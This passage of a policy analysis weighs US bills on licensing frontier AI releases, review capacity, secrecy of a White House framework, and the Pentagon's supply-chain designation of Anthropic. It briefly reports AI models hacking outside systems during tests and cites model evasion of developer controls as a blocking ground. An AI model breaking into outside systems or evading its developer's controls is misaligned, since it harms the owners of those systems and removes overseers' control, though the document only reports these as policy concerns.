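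Commerce might have to show that the danger was imminent. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. Under that wording, the risk has to exist now, but an attack doesn't have to be close. A convincing test result might therefore be enough to show imminence.

SAFE would be much weaker if testers made the same finding in October 2027, because its standards wouldn't apply yet and the Secretary would have only the emergency power. The developer would argue that the fault was no immediate danger, since its own testers had found it and nobody outside the company could use the model. FRONTIER's frameworks wouldn't be due until March 2028.

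The best outcome under any of these bills would be to let vetted vaccine researchers use the model in October while the developer fixes the filters for everyone else. Congress should therefore let the regulator approve a model for named users or specific purposes, so that officials don't have to choose between a full release and no release.

### The argument for licensing

The main argument has five steps.

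1. Some releases could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. A developer receives the profit from an early release but would pay only part of the cost of a disaster.
3. Developers will therefore sometimes want to release a model when the public would be better off waiting.
4. Fines and lawsuits come too late to prevent the harm.
5. Someone who doesn't profit from the release should therefore have to approve it first.

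A hypothetical example shows why the second step matters. A company worth $900 billion can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model a month early, but doing so adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The public's expected loss is $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $90 million. The company therefore expects to profit from releasing early, even though the public's expected loss is twice the company's extra earnings.

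Supporters of stronger rules also doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress made the mistake of relying on social media companies to do so.

Developers may care about more than short-term profit. Anthropic, for example, paused its general releases without a government order. But a cautious company loses customers to less cautious rivals, so its restraint may not last unless those rivals are also required to hold back.

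A better reply is that the first step applies much more to open-weight models, and to models that could help someone spread a contagious virus, than to closed models whose main danger is their use in hacking. The argument therefore supports licensing some releases, but it doesn't show that every frontier model needs approval. It also assumes that the regulator would usually decide better than the developer, which opponents dispute.

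### The arguments against it

**Licensing could be slow.** Developers would have to wait for officials to review a model before releasing it, and the agency may not have enough staff to do this quickly. CAISI can afford roughly 40 technical employees, who provide 480 staff-months of work a year. If developers submitted 30 models a year and each review took ten people one month, the reviews would need 300 staff-months. But developers often release models close together. Six submissions in one month would need 60 people, so a queue would form even though the agency had enough staff on average.

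Congress could set a deadline for the government's review, after which a model may be released even if the review is unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises this feature of a proposal from OpenAI, because the review's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. As a compromise, Congress could automatically allow limited access after the first missed deadline and general release after a second. Neither automatic permission should apply to open-weight models.

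**Requiring approval could favour established companies.** If approval costs $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of that revenue. A start-up with $100 million in the bank spends 20% of its cash, and still has to pay its staff while it waits. Established companies could also lobby for standards that suit their own methods.

Congress can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. The July version of FRONTIER would send only very large developers to licensed verifiers, and an endorsement published by Capitol Releases praises it for leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". But an exemption could miss a small company with a dangerous model. It would be safer to cover every model with sufficiently dangerous abilities and charge developers for tests in proportion to their revenue.

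**Regulators may not be able to judge a model's risks and benefits before its release.** Tests miss some abilities, and nobody knows in advance which discoveries a model will make possible. If officials wrongly block a release, they may never learn what the model would have made possible.

But developers face the same uncertainty, so leaving the decision to them doesn't make it better informed, and they have money at stake. Officials' ignorance is still a good reason to let them block a release only over dangers that testers can demonstrate. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers sets such a limit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The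 harm would have to be above the same threshold that California and FRONTIER use.

Those limits would prevent an official from blocking a model over a minor bypass. But Anthropic would be subject to the law, and the word "imminent" could make the power useless before release, because no attacker would have the model yet. A demonstrated ability to cause harm on that scale would be a better test than proof that an attack is close.

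Requiring government approval before release seems easiest to justify for open-weight models and for models found to pose a serious biological risk. For most other closed models, mandatory tests and a short emergency order would give officials time to act without delaying every release.

### Disclosure with liability

The main alternative to licensing is to make developers publish their safety plans, submit to audits, and pay for the harm they cause. It relies on the fact that developers know their own models better than any regulator does. With published plans and audits, customers and investors can avoid careless companies. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm, even from dangers officials haven't thought of. This approach would provide much of the benefit of licensing without making developers wait for approval.

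Liability works fairly well for ordinary damage, such as a coding agent breaking into another company's computers, because the victim is easy to identify and the developer can afford to pay. It works badly for the largest disasters. In the earlier example, even a fully liable company would have an expected loss of only $90 million.

Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer would have its own money at risk and could refuse to cover a reckless release. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion in damages either. Liability also depends on proving what caused the harm, and a biological attack may leave little evidence of which model the attacker used.

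Disclosure has a different weakness. It informs people about a danger but doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Customers may even prefer a more dangerous model because it is more capable. Publication can also show attackers where to look, so some findings have to stay confidential. Disclosure and liability are worthwhile in any system, but catastrophic risks also require an emergency power.

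### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Passing a major AI bill in the remaining month would be very difficult. The July version of FRONTIER had already stalled. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee session on it in September and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan still lists the bill as pending in committee (*US HB9925*, 2026).

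Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees from January. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models hacked outside systems during tests. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

Rival committees could still slow a bill down. House leaders sent FRONTIER to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and SAFE's liability rules may also interest the Judiciary Committee. Each committee can demand changes to the parts it oversees. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She has worked with Republican Mike Rounds on a letter urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate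 Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

Supporters will need more bipartisan cooperation. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Hashim and colleagues count SAFE as the only bipartisan bill of the three, and it has one Republican sponsor.

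The largest obstacle is therefore getting President Trump to sign. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. If Trump signed MONITOR, he would also be approving a licensing system days or months after his own executive order ruled one out, though his administration has since shown that it wants some control over releases.

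A deal might trade that control for limits on state laws, which Trump has sought since 2025. The Senate talks combined the two in September. But SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place, and adding a provision to override them would lose Democratic votes. Roll Call noted in June that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the issue.

The most likely compromise is probably close to the July version of FRONTIER, with audits, incident reports, a short emergency power and a narrow override of state laws. Full licensing looks unlikely while Trump is president, unless a serious attack changes Republicans' minds. Even SAFE might have little effect on releases during his term, because most of its duties would begin under the next president if he signed it after 20 July 2027.

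## Preventing favouritism, secrecy and needless delay

A power to block dangerous models can also be used against a company that the president dislikes. Even well-meaning officials can do harm by keeping their rules secret, or by waiting longer than they need to because nobody will blame them for the delay.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Military purchasing provides the best evidence of what broad discretion permits. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of the Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

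Pete Hegseth, the department's head, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models. These options meant treating Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

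Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry. Its staff can't fully inspect how Claude reaches an answer, and Anthropic trains every new version, so if the company objected to a war, it could in theory alter the next model in ways testers would miss. Officials also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

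Anthropic answered that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each version first. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

Two courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court at length.

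| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | A 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it stated its terms openly | Yes, because motive doesn't matter |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to a refused contract term |
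| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the different definitions explain part of the split. But the courts disagree outright about retaliation and the right to a hearing.

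On retaliation, the California court's account is more convincing. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Emil Michael wrote the memo while he was also negotiating the contract. The department's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence chief. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

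The appeals court can still reasonably argue that the text of the 2018 law covers a supplier with good motives. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

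The two designations show how much depends on a law's wording, although neither stopped Anthropic from releasing a model and they don't prove that the June export controls were retaliation. Congress should list the dangers that justify blocking a release, and state that a developer's public opinions and refusal of a government contract are not among them. Officials who are negotiating with a company should stay out of decisions about its models. Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so this conflict of interest could easily come up again.

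### Early access as a political favour

The Center for American Progress says a president could abuse this power by giving one party early access to a model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened.

Giving only one election campaign early access is a serious risk because models fall under the June order for being good at hacking. The campaign could use the model to repair its own systems, but a dishonest staff member could also use it to search for flaws in the other campaign's. The simplest rule is to give the main parties access on the same day and the same terms, or to give it to none of them.

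Pressure could also affect a model's output. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) welcomes the June order's rejection of licensing, but warns that a future government could use the review to press developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. Congress can forbid officials from attaching conditions unrelated to the danger under review.

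A public list of trusted partners would make favouritism easier to spot, but thieves could also use it to choose which organisations to attack. Officials could give the list to congressional leaders of both parties immediately and publish it when the model reaches the public.

### What the government could publish

Several senators asked the administration about the August framework before Congress returned from its summer recess, according to the Center for American Progress. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a records request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued four federal offices to enforce that request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 9 September, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy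 and Technology wrote to the president. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute from the right, and Public Citizen from the left. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The letter accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but it demands the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. An earlier statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, compared this with banking, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. Developers need to know the rules, though they don't need the government's test questions.

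| Part of the framework | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers, who decides, and the deadlines | Yes | Developers can plan, and attackers learn little |
| Its legal basis and how a developer can object | Yes | Courts and Congress can check it |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Yes | Outsiders can look for favouritism |
| How reviewers protect a model from theft | In outline | Full details would help a thief |
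| Cyber test questions and the exact threshold | No | Developers could train for the test, and attackers would learn what officials fear |
| Software flaws found during a review | After repair | Earlier publication would invite attacks |

Some companies may speak more frankly about their models if the discussions stay private. That is a good reason to keep what they disclose in a review confidential, but not to keep the rules of the review secret.

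### How the rules can favour large developers

The White House showed the framework only to selected companies, and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Companies that know the rules early can prepare for them. Suppose a large developer has already built the secure system that reviewers need, while a start-up learns of the requirement only when it submits its model and takes six weeks to comply. If the review itself takes 30 days, the large developer waits 30 days and the start-up waits 72. For a start-up that spends $10 million a month, the extra six weeks cost about $14 million.

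Published rules can favour large firms too, because many compliance costs are about the same for a company of any size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%, and concentration among those suppliers had risen by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising. AI is a different market, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

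For now, the secrecy probably hurts few companies directly, because few can build a state-of-the-art model. It would hurt more of them if officials extended the framework to open-weight models, as they have considered, because developers who had no part in writing the rules would then have to follow them.

Stout also argues that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, so reviewing each release may create a bottleneck that only rich companies can get through. The claim about gradual improvement looks wrong, given how far Mythos Preview surpassed a model only two months older, but the bottleneck is a real danger. The government could reduce it by publishing the rules and lending small developers a ready-made system for secure testing.

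### Why reviewers tend to wait

Officials are more likely to be blamed for a bad release than for a needless delay, partly because the patients whom a delayed model would have helped will probably never know. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he couldn't find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a new drug, but hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

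A simple calculation shows how blame can distort a decision. If a bad release costs *k* times as much as needlessly delaying a good one, waiting is better when:

chance that the model is bad > 1 / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the public would lose four times as much from a bad release as from a needless delay. Officials should then delay a model only if the chance that it is bad exceeds 20%. But if a reviewer expects 19 times as much blame for a bad release as for a needless delay, delaying is safer for the reviewer whenever that chance exceeds 5%. The reviewer would then have reason to delay models with a risk between 5% and 20%, even though the public would be better off if they were released.

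Drug approval also shows that the right amount of caution varies. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compared the harm of approving useless drugs with the harm of rejecting good ones. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. The paper estimated that the best figure was 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer drugs.

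The same is true of AI. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, *k* could be 1,000, and a reviewer would be right to delay its release at a risk of 0.1%. That much caution would waste most of the early benefits of a model whose main danger is finding minor software flaws.

### What each safeguard costs

Written reasons make officials commit to an explanation before they know how a court will react. The reasons should name the danger, the evidence and the narrower measures that officials considered. In an emergency, even a day's delay could help an attacker, so a one-page order should be enough at first, with a full explanation a week later. Officials can leave secret details out of the public version. Reasons are harder to obtain when influence is informal. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, were recently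 asked to report informally to a White House office. The law should therefore require them to record any outside request to change a finding.

Fixed deadlines discourage delay, but they can also make reviewers rush. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though the FDA disputed the paper's data.

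A drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its review deadline. Allowing an AI model to be released by default when the deadline passes is riskier, and it fails if the agency lacks staff. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, the agency can finish two reviews in that time, and developers submit five models on the same day. Three would be released without a full review, and a developer with a worrying model would have a reason to submit it when the agency was busiest. The deadline should therefore start only once reviewers have working access to the model, and the agency should be able to extend it once if it publishes a reason. Release by default is tolerable only for a closed model that has passed a quick screening for serious dangers.

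Court review can expose a weak government case, as it did in California. Judges can read classified evidence in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it for the developer. This creates some risk of leaks, but the government often has less to hide than it suggests. In Anthropic's case, it eventually filed its entire record in public. The California court noted that even groups facing a terrorist designation are generally entitled to see the unclassified evidence before they are designated, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency.

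Slow court review is a bigger problem. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, giving more weight to military needs in wartime than to one company's losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Open-weight developers could match a blocked model's general abilities in less than 200 days. Congress should require a first ruling within about two weeks and let the block stay in force until then to limit the risk to security.

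Reports to Congress take little effort, but they can become a formality. One of the laws that Hegseth used required him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and the committees didn't ask for more. A report should go to both parties and include the test results. Wider circulation makes leaks more likely, so the most sensitive findings should go only to members who already handle intelligence.

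Expiry dates put the burden on officials to show that a danger remains. But an order might lapse while the danger is still there, especially if the agency is short of staff, so officials should be able to renew it with fresh evidence. If an order lapses by mistake, they can restrict a closed model again, but they can't recall published weights. An order covering weights should therefore stay in force while a court considers a renewal.

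Congressional override would rarely work against a determined president, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress has generally been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. A better version would end any block after six months unless Congress voted to extend it. This could weaken security more than the other safeguards would, because a divided Congress might let a necessary block lapse, and a rich developer could lobby for that. Automatic expiry would suit long restrictions on closed models but not emergency orders or open weights.

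Publishing statistics on review times would reveal delays with little extra work. The agency should report the typical and longest reviews, with separate figures for large and small developers to show whether small ones wait longer. Because only a few dozen models would be reviewed each year, the figures could reveal that a company has an unreleased model, so the agency should withhold each figure until the models it covers are released. It should also publish how many serious faults reviewers found and how many they missed, because otherwise the easiest way to improve the statistics would be to test less.
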